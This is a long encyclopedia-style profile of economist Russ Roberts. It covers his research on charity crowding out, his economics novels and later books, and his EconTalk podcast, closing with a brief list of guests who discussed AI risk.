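# Russ Roberts: economist, EconTalk host and president of Shalem College

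## Who is Russ Roberts, and what did he do as an academic economist?

Russ Roberts (born 1954) is an American economist. He has hosted the weekly interview podcast EconTalk since 2006 and has been president of Shalem College, a liberal arts college in Jerusalem, since March 2021. Before the podcast he was a university economist and teacher. His best-known research paper, from 1984, is about what happens to private charity when the government starts helping the poor, and economists still argue about its conclusion.

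### Training and posts

Roberts earned a BA in economics with highest honors from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 1975 and a PhD from the University of Chicago in 1981. His adviser was Gary Becker, later a Nobel laureate, who applied economics to subjects most economists had left alone, such as marriage and crime. Roberts wrote his thesis on the design of government transfer programs, which give money or goods to particular groups of people.

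Roberts, in *Russ Roberts CV*, a list that runs to about 2009, gives the rank and dates of each post:

| Years | Post |
| --- | --- |
| 1980–87 | Assistant professor of political science and economics, University of Rochester |
| 1985–87 | National Fellow and visiting scholar, Hoover Institution (a policy research center at Stanford University) |
| 1986–87 | Visiting assistant professor of economics, Stanford |
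| 1987–89 | Visiting associate professor of economics, University of California, Los Angeles |
| 1989–91 | Visiting associate professor of business economics, Olin School of Business, Washington University in St. Louis |
| 1991–99 | Director, Management Center, Olin School of Business |
| From 2003 | Professor of economics, George Mason University; distinguished scholar at its Mercatus Center, which does research on markets and policy; research fellow, Hoover Institution |

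Between 1999 and 2003, Roberts's only new listed position was a seat on the advisory board of the Library of Economics and Liberty, the website that later hosted EconTalk. He moved to the Hoover Institution full-time in 2012.

Shalem College's announcement of his appointment, *A New Leader for “an Educational Startup in the Startup Nation”* (2020), describes Roberts as the founding director of the St. Louis center, which it calls by its later name, the Center for Experiential Learning. His program sent MBA students to consult for companies and nonprofits in the city on more than 100 projects. Roberts also won teaching awards. Rochester's student association named him the best undergraduate teacher in 1984, and he won Olin's award for the best teacher of juniors and seniors in 1990 and 1991.

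Roberts is probably now a Visiting Fellow at the Hoover Institution, the title Hoover used in 2026 when it announced that it would help produce video versions of EconTalk. The biography on his website lists him as the John and Jean De Nault Research Fellow, a title he already held in 2020, but the biography is undated and so may be less current.

### What he learned at Chicago

As a first-year graduate student, Roberts sat in on Becker's class without enrolling. Becker called on him anyway and, according to an account that Shalem College quotes, Roberts got the question wrong every time. He learned price theory from the class, Chicago's version of microeconomics, which explains people's choices by what they give up to make them and how their choices change when they would have to give up more or less. In a 2019 interview with Tyler Cowen, his former George Mason colleague, Roberts said he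 was proud of his training, which he described as "the relentless application of price theory to the world" (*Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator (Ep. 68)*, Conversations with Tyler).

Roberts regards the textbook "economic man," who never gives anything away, as a straw man. In an article on charity for Econlib, the Library of Economics and Liberty, he wrote that economists had long known how much altruism matters, and that their contribution is to notice that people do less of a virtuous thing when it gets more expensive. He explained most giving as "self-interested altruism," the pleasure of seeing other people helped. A donor who gives for the pleasure of seeing the poor helped has no particular reason to care who helps them.

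### The 1984 paper

Roberts published "A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers" in the *Journal of Political Economy* in February 1984. The paper is about crowding out, the fall in private giving that happens when government pays for the same purpose. "Positive" means that the model is meant to describe what governments and donors do, not what they ought to do.

A donor with an income of $1,000 might want a poor family to have $100 in all. With no government program, the donor gives $100 and keeps $900. If the state taxes the donor $40 and gives the money to the family, the donor cuts the gift to $60. The family still has $100 and the donor still keeps $900, so the only change is that $40 now comes through the state. When the state's transfer reaches $100, private gifts for that purpose stop.

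Suppose a donor with income *y* keeps *c*, gives *g* to the family and pays a tax *t*, all of which also goes to the family. Then *c + g + t = y*. The family receives *F = g + t*, so *c + F = y* whatever the tax is. The donor therefore faces the same trade-off between private spending and the family's income as before, makes the same choice, and lowers *g* by a dollar for every dollar of *t*.

Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, had derived the dollar-for-dollar result two years before Roberts, and had pointed out that a government achieves no net transfer until it has driven private contributions to zero. Roberts added politics to the analysis. In his model, as he summarized it, private charity and public transfers are determined at the same time, and the political outcome is that the government "overprovides," giving the poor more than altruistic taxpayers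 would like, which leaves private charity at zero.

Politicians might push the transfer that far because below $100 the program gains the family nothing. A politician who wants the support of recipients, or of anyone who wants them to have more than the donors want them to have, has to go past that point. If the transfer goes to $120, the donor would like to take $20 back but can't, and the gift stays at zero.

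Private charity therefore may not fill the gap when the state cuts welfare, though people sometimes cite crowding out to argue that it will. In the example, a cut from $120 to $110 brings no private gift, because the family still has more than the donor wanted it to have. Donors give again only when the transfer falls below $100. In the Econlib article, Roberts wrote that private charity would certainly grow if the government withdrew, but probably not by enough to match what the government had spent, since many people would leave the giving to others. He argued for a private system on the grounds that it would be more innovative, and conceded that it would be smaller.

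### What happened in the 1930s

Roberts argued that this switch actually took place in the United States during the Great Depression of the 1930s, when the federal government began to intervene in relief. By the early 1980s Americans were giving more than $50 billion a year to charity, but he observed that very little of it went to the poor.

Local governments had helped the poor since colonial times, and Roberts did not claim otherwise. They did so mostly through poorhouses, which were unpleasant, perhaps deliberately. Private charities gave out cash, food or coal outside the poorhouse, case by case, and did more in bad years. For Econlib, Roberts reproduced figures on relief spending in 120 urban areas, in 1929 dollars. Private relief rose from $10.3 million in 1929 to $71.6 million in 1932, then fell to $14.5 million in 1935. Public relief rose from $33.4 million in 1929 to just over $1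 billion in 1935. His other evidence is a single charity, the New York Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor. Its donations peaked at about $2 million in 1932 and had fallen to $603,000 by 1938, a third less than in 1928. In 1939 it merged with another organization and replaced direct aid to the poor with social services that the government did not provide.

The urban figures are weaker evidence than they look. Private relief in 1935 was still about 40% above its 1929 level, so the table shows the end of a surge more than the disappearance of private relief. A more serious problem, which Gruber and Hungerman (2005) pointed out in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, is that before 1933 the "private" column included public money that governments had passed to private agencies. In August 1933 the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, the New Deal's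 relief agency, ordered that public agencies handle public funds. Recorded private spending would therefore have dropped even if donations had stayed the same. This problem affects the New York series less because it counts donations, but it covers only one charity in one city, and donations would probably have fallen somewhat after the worst of the Depression anyway.

Gruber and Hungerman then tested the idea with better data, which covered the charitable spending of six large Protestant denominations by state and year from 1929 to 1939. To separate the effect of New Deal money from that of the slump that prompted it, they used the seniority of each state's members on the House Appropriations Committee. Seniority brought some states more federal money for reasons unrelated to local churchgoers' generosity. Each dollar of relief spending reduced church spending by about three cents.

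The three-cent estimate does not by itself refute dollar-for-dollar crowding out, because church spending had started at only a tenth of the New Deal's eventual size. Even its complete collapse would have come to about ten cents per dollar of New Deal spending. The estimated fall was around 30% of church spending, enough to account for virtually all of the decline between 1933 and 1939. This supports Roberts fairly well on the narrower historical point that federal relief led private donors to give less, but not on private charity going to zero.

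### The warm glow reply

The main theoretical answer came from the late James Andreoni. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni 1988) showed that if donors care only about the total that reaches the cause, the share of people who give anything shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Since many people do give, the model must be missing something. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni 1990) proposed that people also value the act of giving, a motive he called "warm glow." In the example above, the donor now cares about *g* as well as *F*. A $40 tax is no longer a perfect substitute for a $40 gift, so the donor might cut the gift only to $70. The family would then end up with $110, and crowding out would be 75%.

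Laboratory experiments support him. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes one in which each participant had $10 to split with a charity. The experimenters ensured that any gift only replaced money the charity would have received anyway. Someone who cared only about the charity's total had no reason to give, but participants gave about 20% of their money on average.

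The effect is hard to find outside the laboratory. In *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, Ribar and Wilhelm (2002) followed 125 American international relief and development organizations from 1986 to 1992 and found little sign that government funding displaced donations. They also suggested why experiments and field data might differ. When a cause has many donors, it is already well funded, so another dollar to it matters less to each of them. The pleasure of giving may then be the only motive left at the margin, and government funding doesn't affect that pleasure.

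A meta-analysis by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers, *Government support and charitable donations* (2016), found that an extra dollar of government support went with an average fall of 64 cents in donations in experiments, but an average rise of 6 cents in other data. The visibility of the tax may partly explain the difference, since few taxpayers know which of their dollars went to which cause. According to the IZA World of Labor review, crowding out was complete when experimenters told participants that a tax on their own money was paying for the charity's support, and small when they left the source unclear.

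A defender of Roberts could reply that most of these studies look at charities that still attract donations, while his claim was about a kind of charity that had mostly vanished. If private giving to the poor is already at zero, more welfare spending has nothing left to crowd out, so his model implies a modern estimate near zero. This reply is partly persuasive for domestic poverty relief, but not for the organizations that Ribar and Wilhelm studied, which have both public and private funding. For those, the pure model predicts that donors would cut back dollar for dollar.

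Even so, the paper has kept its place in the literature. Andreoni (2013) chose two papers, one by Warr and one by Roberts, to represent crowding out in his anthology of the field, *The Economics of Philanthropy and Fundraising, Volume I*.

### The rest of the research, and the ideas behind it

Roberts spent the rest of the 1980s on related questions. In *A taxonomy of public provision* (1985), he extended his approach from poor relief to public services in general, and classed farm aid, the postal service and public education as provided purely for redistributive reasons. He argued that the surplus of applicants for postal and teaching jobs was hard to explain unless the people who supply a public service also profit from it. In *The Interaction Between Public and Private Spending*, a 1989 working paper at Washington University, he disputed the usual assumption that government spending is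 unaffected by what citizens want. He also wrote on blood donation, price controls and price discrimination. The run of journal articles on his CV stops in 1992, and his first novel about economics came out two years later.

Roberts's politics are consistent with his research but don't follow from it. He calls himself a classical liberal, someone who favors limited government, free markets and personal responsibility. When Cowen asked him in Conversations with Tyler where he wanted more regulation than the average American does, he couldn't think of anything. With some prompting, he accepted higher capital requirements for banks, because governments can't credibly promise not to bail them out.

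The other idea that runs through his later work is emergent order, or spontaneous order, which is a pattern that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone directing it. The usual example is a city's bread supply. Farmers, millers, bakers and drivers each look after their own business, and the shops have bread every morning though nobody is in charge of supplying it. Roberts took this idea mainly from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among all those people. The Hayek book that influenced him most is *The Fatal Conceit*. He told Cowen that he had come to it late, some 15 or 20 years before their conversation, which would be around the time he joined George Mason. His papers on charity came before Hayek's influence and reflect his training under Becker.

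Milton Friedman, the best-known Chicago advocate of free markets, had taught Becker, who called him the greatest living teacher he had ever had. Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which treats self-interest as one human motive among many, is more important to Roberts than *The Wealth of Nations*.

By 2019 Roberts had become uneasy about the kind of work that had built his academic reputation. He told Cowen that at 26, just out of graduate school, he had believed his models described the world, when at best they gave him some insight into it. He had also once thought that only the other side's statistical studies were bad. Now he doubted that any studies were very good, or that economists based their views on them.

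## What do his books and videos argue?

Roberts wrote his first three books as novels to teach the price theory he had learned at Chicago to people who would never take a course in it. His later books are more about what that theory leaves out.

### The first two novels

In *The Choice* (1994), the ghost of the English economist David Ricardo visits an American television manufacturer who wants protection from Japanese imports. Ricardo, who explained why countries gain from trade, tells the manufacturer that a country can get televisions by building them or by making something else, such as medicines, and trading it for them. If trading takes fewer workers, a tariff that forces the country to build its own televisions makes it poorer overall, even though the television factory keeps its jobs.

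*The Invisible Heart* (2001) is a love story set at a private high school in Washington. An economics teacher who trusts markets debates an English teacher who wants the government to protect people from them. The economics teacher argues that firms that treat customers badly lose them to competitors, and that rules meant to protect people often take away options they would have chosen.

### The Price of Everything

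Roberts thinks *The Price of Everything* (2008) is his best novel. It opens on the night of an earthquake near Stanford University. Ramon Fernandez, a student and tennis star who came from Cuba as a child, goes looking for a flashlight. Home Depot has kept its usual prices and sold out, while Big Box, a fictional giant retailer, has doubled its prices and has plenty of stock. Ramon buys what he needs there, then sees an immigrant mother who can't afford baby food and diapers. He makes a speech, takes up a collection for her and starts planning a protest at Stanford, where Big Box is a major donor. Ruth Lieber, the provost and an economics professor, gets to know him and gradually changes how he thinks about prices. RealClearMarkets' *Book Review* (2008) quotes her reply when Ramon praises Home Depot for not profiting from him: "they didn't save a flashlight for you either."

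Suppose a store has 100 flashlights at $10 when the power fails. The first 50 customers buy two each, one as a spare, and later customers get none. At $20, most of those first customers buy only one, and people with candles at home may buy none, so the same stock reaches up to twice as many households.

The higher price also attracts supply. A trader a few hours away can buy 80 flashlights at $10 each and spend $400 on a van and a day's work, for a total cost of $15 per flashlight. The trader loses $400 if the flashlights sell at $10 and makes $400 if they sell at $20. When enough vans have arrived, the price falls back toward $15. A store that expects to be able to raise prices in an emergency also has a reason to keep extra stock in ordinary times.

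Ruth's larger subject is the price system, in which buyers and sellers learn from changing prices what is scarce and adjust. In one of her examples, someone finds a new use for lead, so its price rises, mines produce more, and other users switch to substitutes where they can. None of them needs to know what the new use is. Roberts returned to this idea in *It's a Wonderful Loaf*, an animated poem about emergent order in a city's bread supply.

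The obvious objection is that a price measures what people can pay as well as how much they need something. A rich household may buy a third flashlight at $20 while a poor one goes without. In the novel's opening, the mother badly needed diapers but couldn't buy them. This Week at the Library's *The Price of Everything* (2013), a sympathetic reader's review, recounts Ruth's argument that Big Box still had supplies for the mother, but adds that it was really the crowd that met her need.

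Ruth's answer is partly that low prices don't help the poor if the shelves are empty. She also points out that a century ago most Americans had no refrigerator or central heating, and that rich and poor alike now generally have both. She credits this change to the profits that reward people for inventing and supplying things.

The first part of that answer is a stronger argument against first come, first served than against a limit of one flashlight per customer at the old price. Such a limit would also spread the stock and wouldn't exclude the poor, though it wouldn't bring in any vans. The second part is an argument for markets in general, and it doesn't help the mother at the till. Arnold Kling, an economist who praised the novel for Econlib (2008), thought it probably wouldn't overcome the intuition that nobody should take advantage of people in distress. He wanted economists to argue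 that charity or government, rather than sellers, should support such people, and to show that this support would reliably arrive. That is hard to promise after an earthquake, at least on the first night.

Large retailers in real life also tend not to behave like Big Box. In a 2017 Econlib reply to Richard Thaler, a Nobel laureate who opposes raising prices in a crisis, an economist accepted that chains such as Wal-Mart stock up in advance and hold their prices to protect their reputations. The economist argued that allowing higher prices would lead one-time sellers to bring in more goods. That seems a better defence than the novel's, since it doesn't require the main store in town to double its prices.

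Ramon is a fairly easy opponent for Ruth in *The Price of Everything*. One admiring reader on Goodreads thought a stronger opponent would have given her more counterarguments.

### Bailouts, and Keynes against Hayek

In *Gambling with Other People's Money* (2010), Roberts blames the 2008 financial crisis on the government's habit of rescuing the creditors of failed financial firms. If a bank invests $3 of its own money and $97 it has borrowed, a 3% fall in its investments wipes out its own money, and any further losses fall on its lenders. Lenders earn only interest however well the bank does, so they would normally refuse to fund such a risky firm or charge it much more. If they expect a rescue, they have little reason to do either. Roberts said on Conversations with Tyler that past bailouts had made lenders more careless, mainly when they lent to other institutions, and that people who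 blame deregulation misread the evidence. His explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one, that many lenders wrongly thought mortgage securities were safe.

In 2010, Roberts and the filmmaker John Papola released *Fear the Boom and Bust*, a rap video in which John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek argue about recessions. Keynes argues that one person's spending is another's income, so when everyone cuts back at once, the economy can stay depressed until the government spends more. Hayek blames the boom that came before. He says cheap credit leads businesses to start long projects as though people had saved enough to complete them, and the bust comes when it turns out they hadn't. The 2011 sequel, *Fight of the Century*, puts the two men in a boxing ring.

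The videos have more than 12 million views. Roberts told Tim Ferriss in *Russ Roberts on Lessons from F.A. Hayek and Nassim Taleb* that part of the aim was just to let people know Hayek existed. He added that Keynes won their real contest in the 1930s, when Hayek tried to build a rival model of the economy.

### The exchange with Krugman

The sequel came out during a dispute over Keynesian stimulus, government spending or tax cuts meant to raise total demand in a recession. In August 2011 Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate and *New York Times* columnist, wrote that cutting government spending would depress the weak economy further, and that many historical studies confirmed this. Roberts complained that Krugman hadn't linked to any of them. In his reply, which the John Locke Foundation (2011) reposted, he pointed out that federal spending fell about 55% in 1946 without the depression that Keynesians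 had predicted. Keynesians can answer that households came out of the war with large savings and many things they wanted to buy.

That October Roberts went further in a paragraph that Econlib (2011) reproduced. He called the evidence for Keynesianism "very mixed" and said most economists took sides because of their ideology. Krugman, he wrote, was "a Keynesian because he wants bigger government," and he himself was against Keynesianism because he wanted smaller government. He wasn't sure it was meaningful to ask whose evidence was better, though he allowed that decisive evidence might turn up one day. The Econlib blogger who quoted the paragraph, normally an ally, was shocked by part of it.

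In a reply to Roberts reprinted in A2 Political Ideologies' *Keynesianism Pt. 3* (2012), Krugman conceded that some statistical work had seemed to show economies growing after austerity. But he said this work had inferred policy changes from the data, and the episodes of stimulus and austerity it identified didn't match what governments had actually done. When economists used historical records to find real policy changes, the results "turned clearly Keynesian." Krugman also thought Roberts was wrong to assume that his opponents were mirror images of himself. In lines quoted by Consulting by RPM (2011), a blog hostile to him, Krugman wrote that he tried not to choose his economics to suit his politics, but admitted that he might sometimes fall short.

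Other economists doubted that the size of government had much to do with Keynesianism. Simon Wren-Lewis, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, saw no theoretical reason why wanting a larger state should make anyone a Keynesian, since most modern Keynesians accept a large role for monetary policy. The Money Illusion's *Big government is not Keynesianism (and vice versa.)* gave counterexamples: the eurozone has very big governments but rejected stimulus, while Australia has a relatively small one and used it, as did George W. Bush in 2008. The post agreed that Keynesians favor bigger government on average, so Roberts was partly right that the two views go together.

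Roberts then asked his critics what evidence could persuade them to stop supporting massive government spending. One of them, Daniel Kuehn, answered on his blog, Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2011), that he would stop when the economy no longer needed the spending or when debt became the bigger problem. Kuehn was describing when to use the policy, but Roberts had probably wanted to know what would change Kuehn's mind about the theory.

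Krugman had the stronger argument about evidence. Anyone, whatever their politics, can check whether a government really cut its budget in a given year, and getting it wrong makes a study worse. Roberts had a better point in 2015, when he complained that Krugman cited events as proof of his model if they fitted it and blamed other factors if they didn't. But other factors often do matter, and the same complaint applies to Roberts's use of 1946. Econlib (2015) recounts Krugman's reply, which didn't name Roberts.

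### How far studies can settle policy

Roberts's wider doubts about empirical work come from Hayek's Nobel lecture, "The Pretense of Knowledge." Hayek warned against "scientism," work that looks scientific and so convinces people they understand something they don't. Roberts likes Hayek's comparison with a ball game, where someone could know how every player had slept and whose injury had healed and still be unable to predict the score. Roberts thinks forecasts of recessions or interest rates are no better than predictions of the score, and he distrusts politicians who promise that a policy will create a particular number of jobs.

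He is more convincing when he criticizes a particular statistic. He told Conversations with Tyler that figures for median household income understate how much ordinary Americans have gained, because households have changed. A married couple who each earn $40,000 form one household with an income of $80,000. If they divorce, they become two households with $40,000 each, and the median may fall even though nobody earns less. Researchers can test this by adjusting for household size or by following the same people over time. His video series *The Numbers Game* deals with the same kind of measurement problem.

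His general doubt is harder to test, and it can become an excuse. Skeptonomics' blog post *Raising Keynes* granted that politics affects which questions economists ask and how much proof they demand, but called Roberts's appeal to complexity a "cop-out," because economists have plenty of data and some of their models fit it well. If no study can change people's minds, they keep the views they started with, which for Roberts means favoring smaller government. He was more open about this bias than most economists are, but admitting it doesn't correct it.

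### How Adam Smith Can Change Your Life

In his 2014 book, Roberts turned from policy to how people should live, using Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He took his central idea from Smith's sentence "man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely." Smith used "loved" to mean respected, praised and admired as well as cared about, and "lovely" to mean deserving of that regard. Someone admired for work they didn't do is loved without being lovely, and Smith thought such praise wouldn't satisfy them for long.

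According to Smith, people can win respect by being rich, powerful and famous, or by being wise and virtuous. He told the story of a poor man's son who envies the rich and spends his life becoming one of them, then finds in old age that he has given up too much for things that don't make him content. Roberts finds the story a little condescending. In an EconTalk conversation with the economist Ross Levine (Hoover Institution, 2026), he joked that the gadgets of Smith's day were ear pickers and toothpicks, and wondered whether Smith would be more forgiving of people who want today's.

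People judge whether they deserve respect by imagining what Smith called an impartial spectator, someone who watches their conduct but has no stake in it. Levine described this as a conscience that children develop from other people's approval and disapproval, beginning with their parents' smiles. If conscience comes from other people's approval, Smith's advice has a problem, because a society that admires wealth however people get it may teach its members to feel they deserve respect when they don't. Levine thought Smith worried about this too, because such a society rewards fraud and force.

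All of this is consistent with price theory, but it changes the account of what people are trying to get. Levine contrasted Smith with the usual economic model, in which a person's happiness depends on what they consume, regardless of what the people around them think or do.

### Wild Problems

Roberts's most recent book, *Wild Problems* (2022), began with a friend who had listed the costs and benefits of having a child with his wife and still couldn't decide. A wild problem is a major life decision, such as whether to marry, that data and calculation cannot settle and that helps determine who the person becomes. Getting from one city to another is a tame problem, because it is clear what counts as success. Kling, who also reviewed this book for Econlib, noticed that most wild problems involve people close to us, while economists usually study decisions that affect strangers. This difference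 probably explains why Roberts can trust prices to allocate flashlights while doubting that calculation can settle whether to marry.

His main example is Charles Darwin, who at 29 listed the arguments for and against marrying. Darwin's arguments against were that a wife might make him leave London, he would have to visit her relatives, and children would cost money and might fall ill. One argument in favor was that a wife would at least be better company than a dog. The case against was clearly longer, but Darwin concluded that he should marry and wrote "Q.E.D.", the abbreviation that marks the end of a mathematical proof.

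In a review titled *Wild Problems*, Justin Petrovich (2023) sets out several reasons Roberts gives for why Darwin's list failed. Darwin had never been married, so he could list the visits to relatives but not what it is like to share a life with someone. More data on other couples wouldn't have fixed this, because he needed to know what his own marriage would be like.

Marriage would also change what he wanted. Roberts borrows the "vampire problem" from the philosopher L. A. Paul. People who aren't vampires find drinking blood disgusting, but vampires in imaginary surveys are very happy. It isn't clear whether someone considering becoming a vampire should go by their present tastes or the ones they would have afterwards.

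Finally, a list of pros and cons favors what is easy to write down, such as lost evenings, over flourishing, or living a full and worthwhile life. Roberts counts integrity, purpose and dignity as part of flourishing, and thinks people may reasonably put them first no matter how much pleasure they give up.

He also objects to reducing a person to a single score. Penelope, in the *Odyssey*, has 108 suitors. If she meets them in random order and can't go back to one she has refused, her best chance of picking the best suitor is to turn away the first 40 and then take the next one who beats them all, which works about 37% of the time. (Roberts told Ferriss to reject 37, which is right for 100 suitors.) Roberts replies that there is no "best" husband, because people have many qualities that don't add up to one number. This is a fair point, but part of the problem is the rule's goal, which treats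 the second-best man as no better than the worst. If the suitors' quality is spread evenly over a range and Penelope wants the highest quality on average, she needs to pass over only the first nine or ten.

Instead of the list, Roberts suggests that people work out who they want to be and "privilege your principles." Michael Munger illustrates this rule with a lost wallet in another review called *Wild Problems* (2023). An honest person returns the wallet without estimating the chance of getting caught, and doing so each time makes honesty more of a habit. Roberts also likes the poet Piet Hein's advice that people toss a coin and notice which side they are hoping for, though he warns against simply following their gut. He recommends that people marry someone they enjoy being with, respect and can talk to forever.

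The rule about principles works best where a principle clearly applies, such as whether to return a lost wallet or have an affair. It helps much less with whether to have a child, since an honest and loyal person could choose either way.

The reviews were mostly friendly, with reservations. Law & Liberty's *The Economics of Life* agreed with Roberts but called his thesis common sense and asked who treats every relationship as a calculation. Petrovich thought the last third slipped into self-help clichés but valued the warning against trying to optimize everything. Munger pointed out that Roberts never properly defines a wild problem and mostly explains it by contrast with tame ones.

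A decision theorist would probably start by saying that Darwin's list was a bad one. Cost-benefit analysis weighs entries rather than counting them, so the fear of a lonely old age could outweigh a dozen visits to relatives. On this view, Darwin's conclusion shows only that he listed the wrong things or gave them the wrong weights.

Others think the data are more useful than Roberts allows. In an exchange that includes Cato Unbound's *The Psychology and Economics of Parenting* (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that having more children is more fun than most people realize. Public Discourse reports his figure that married people are 18 percentage points more likely to be "very happy" than the unmarried. That gap doesn't show that marriage causes happiness, since happy people may be more likely to marry, and Kling adds that a survey average may reflect couples who would rather go skiing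 than have children. Still, someone who has never been a parent has some reason to look at how parenthood went for people like them. Roberts relies on a distinction between happiness and fulfillment, but happiness researchers debate that distinction too, as Cato Unbound's *Parents Are Unhappy. But Why?* (2011) explains.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed handling the vampire problem by taking a weighted average of what a person values at different times. Suppose a woman now rates life with a child at 40 and life without one at 60. As a mother she would rate her life at 90, and if she stayed childless she would still rate it at 60. If her present values get a weight of *w*, having the child scores 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*), which is more than 60 whenever *w* is below 0.6. She can therefore analyse the choice if she can guess the 90 and decide how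 much weight to give her present values. Roberts could fairly reply that she can't get *w* from a survey, and that choosing it is much the same as deciding who she wants to be.

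## What is EconTalk, and what has he said there about AI?

EconTalk is a weekly podcast in which Roberts interviews one guest for about an hour. The format has changed little since 2006, but he now covers very different subjects and handles guests he disagrees with very differently.

### How it began

EconTalk grew out of an invitation for Roberts to appear on someone else's podcast. He made it with the Library of Economics and Liberty, which belongs to Liberty Fund, an Indiana foundation. The first episode, released on March 16, 2006, was a conversation about parenting with Don Cox of Boston College. The subject was unusual for an economics show, but less so for Roberts, a student of Gary Becker, who applied economics to family life.

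Roberts interviewed Milton Friedman twice that summer, a few months before Friedman died. The second conversation was about *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman's 1962 book. According to the Hoover Institution, Friedman told him that no major newspaper had reviewed it, though some of its proposals, such as floating exchange rates and an all-volunteer army, later won acceptance. Friedman expected the book's principles to hold for a thousand years and only their applications to become outdated. When an interviewer asked Roberts in 2015 for his most interesting episode, he named two, including a Friedman interview.

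### Format and audience

New episodes come out on Mondays. The website adds transcripts, reading lists and listeners' comments, and other writers sometimes contribute a follow-up post, called an Extra. Each winter listeners vote for their favorite episodes of the past year.

Roberts had made about 700 episodes when Y Combinator (2019) interviewed him, and more than 750 by late 2020. The 1,000th appeared on June 2, 2025, a little over 19 years after the first, an average of almost exactly one a week.

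Reliable audience figures are scarce. Around 2016 each new episode had about 80,000 downloads. The Hoover Institution became the show's video partner in early 2026. One of its videos, an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, had about 22,000 views on Hoover's site within a month of its release that November. Neither number measures how many people listen now. Video episodes appear only on Hoover's site and social channels for the first two weeks, but the audio is still released as before.

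### From economics to everything else

In its early years EconTalk was mostly about economics. Roberts interviewed more than a dozen Nobel laureates, including Becker and Ronald Coase, and often returned to Hayek and Adam Smith. Some of the best material came from people who had used those ideas. Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, told him in 2009 that he had read Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" as an undergraduate. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge later influenced Wales's decision to let anyone edit the encyclopedia.

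That kind of episode is now in the minority. EconTalk released 50 episodes between September 8, 2025 and August 17, 2026, and on a generous count about a quarter of them dealt with economics or business. The others included two on the *Iliad*, one on playing golf alone and one on Tom Cruise. Several were about Israel, the Palestinians or Jewish history. Only two were mainly about AI, and one more was about Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

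Listeners seem to like the mix of topics, but they still like economics. In the survey for 2025, "What Is Capitalism?" came first, with votes from a third of respondents. An episode with a mathematician talking about intuition came second, and one on hotel shampoo and property rights came third. None of that year's AI episodes made the top ten.

Roberts discussed the change in the 1,000th episode, a solo one in which he answered questions from listeners and ChatGPT. According to the episode description (EconTalk, 2025), he explained why the show "isn't only (or even mostly) about economics anymore." The subject of his books had also shifted from prices to how to live.

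### From debate to conversation

The same description promised to explain why debate had given way to conversation, "even about arguments with which he disagrees." His remarks elsewhere probably show some of his reasons. In 2019 he told Tyler Cowen that he no longer thought economists based their views on studies. On June 27, 2023, he told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on EconTalk that when he was younger he had liked to believe people looked for the truth, but that he was now less convinced. He also complained that public argument about vaccines had come down to being for them or against them. Someone who believes all this has little reason to spend an hour trying to win an argument with a guest, and may learn more by finding out how the guest thinks.

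The style probably helps him get guests who would avoid a combative interview. He records in Jerusalem, and in 2026 his guests included Andrew Fox, a former soldier who analyzed Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza, and Ahmed Fouad Alkhatib, who lost dozens of relatives to Israeli bombs and also holds Palestinians partly responsible for Gaza's destruction. Neither man's views would fit easily into a debate. A 2010 *Guardian* editorial praised the show despite calling it "far too trusting of free markets".

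As a result, weak arguments sometimes go unchallenged. Roberts admitted this in the Mowshowitz episode. He had recently interviewed Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist enthusiastic about AI, and Andreessen had called people who fear it something like an apocalyptic cult. Roberts apologized to his listeners for not pushing back harder on what he said was effectively an ad hominem argument.

Roberts also went easy on Cowen in EconTalk (2026), recorded on February 24, 2026. Cowen said that a country's income per person correlates at about 0.95 with its other gains, such as human rights. Roberts, an admirer of Hayek's lecture on false precision, did not ask how those other gains had been measured, and the conversation moved on to Israel's national security.

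Roberts does push at times. Mowshowitz had written that Cowen's and Andreessen's arguments about AI were "bizarrely poor" for such intelligent people, and had looked for a hidden reason why they made them. Roberts told him this was a milder version of what Andreessen had done, and that the arguments might instead be good and Mowshowitz wrong. He then put Cowen's case to Mowshowitz at some length. EconTalk usually makes up for a gentle interview in this way, by having a later guest answer the earlier one. This works for people who listen every week, but someone who hears only the Andreessen episode gets only Andreessen's side.

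It also means that much depends on whom he invites. His most frequent guests share his general outlook. The economist Michael Munger, for example, had appeared 52 times by the autumn of 2026, most recently to argue for caution about giving governments new powers. An EconTalk episode that autumn questioned the influential research that attributes the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, a challenge that would suit a free trader. His choice of guests on AI has been more balanced.

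### The AI guests

Roberts was interested in AI well before ChatGPT. The EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on Inequality, the Future, and Average is Over* was about a 2013 book that predicted which workers would gain from intelligent machines and which would lose. In 2014, Roberts interviewed Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*.

Most of EconTalk's discussion of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, took place in a few months of 2023. In EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), released on April 3, the neuroscientist and writer called AI a threat to the whole species. Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) summarizes his reasoning with a comparison to wild deer. People will build a parking lot over a deer's home without bearing it any malice, and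 the deer will never know why.

On May 8, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, went further, insisting in EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023) that everyone will die once AI becomes smarter than people. A week later, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen replied that people worried about AI hadn't made a convincing case and were too ready to hand power to the state. Andreessen and Mowshowitz were later guests.

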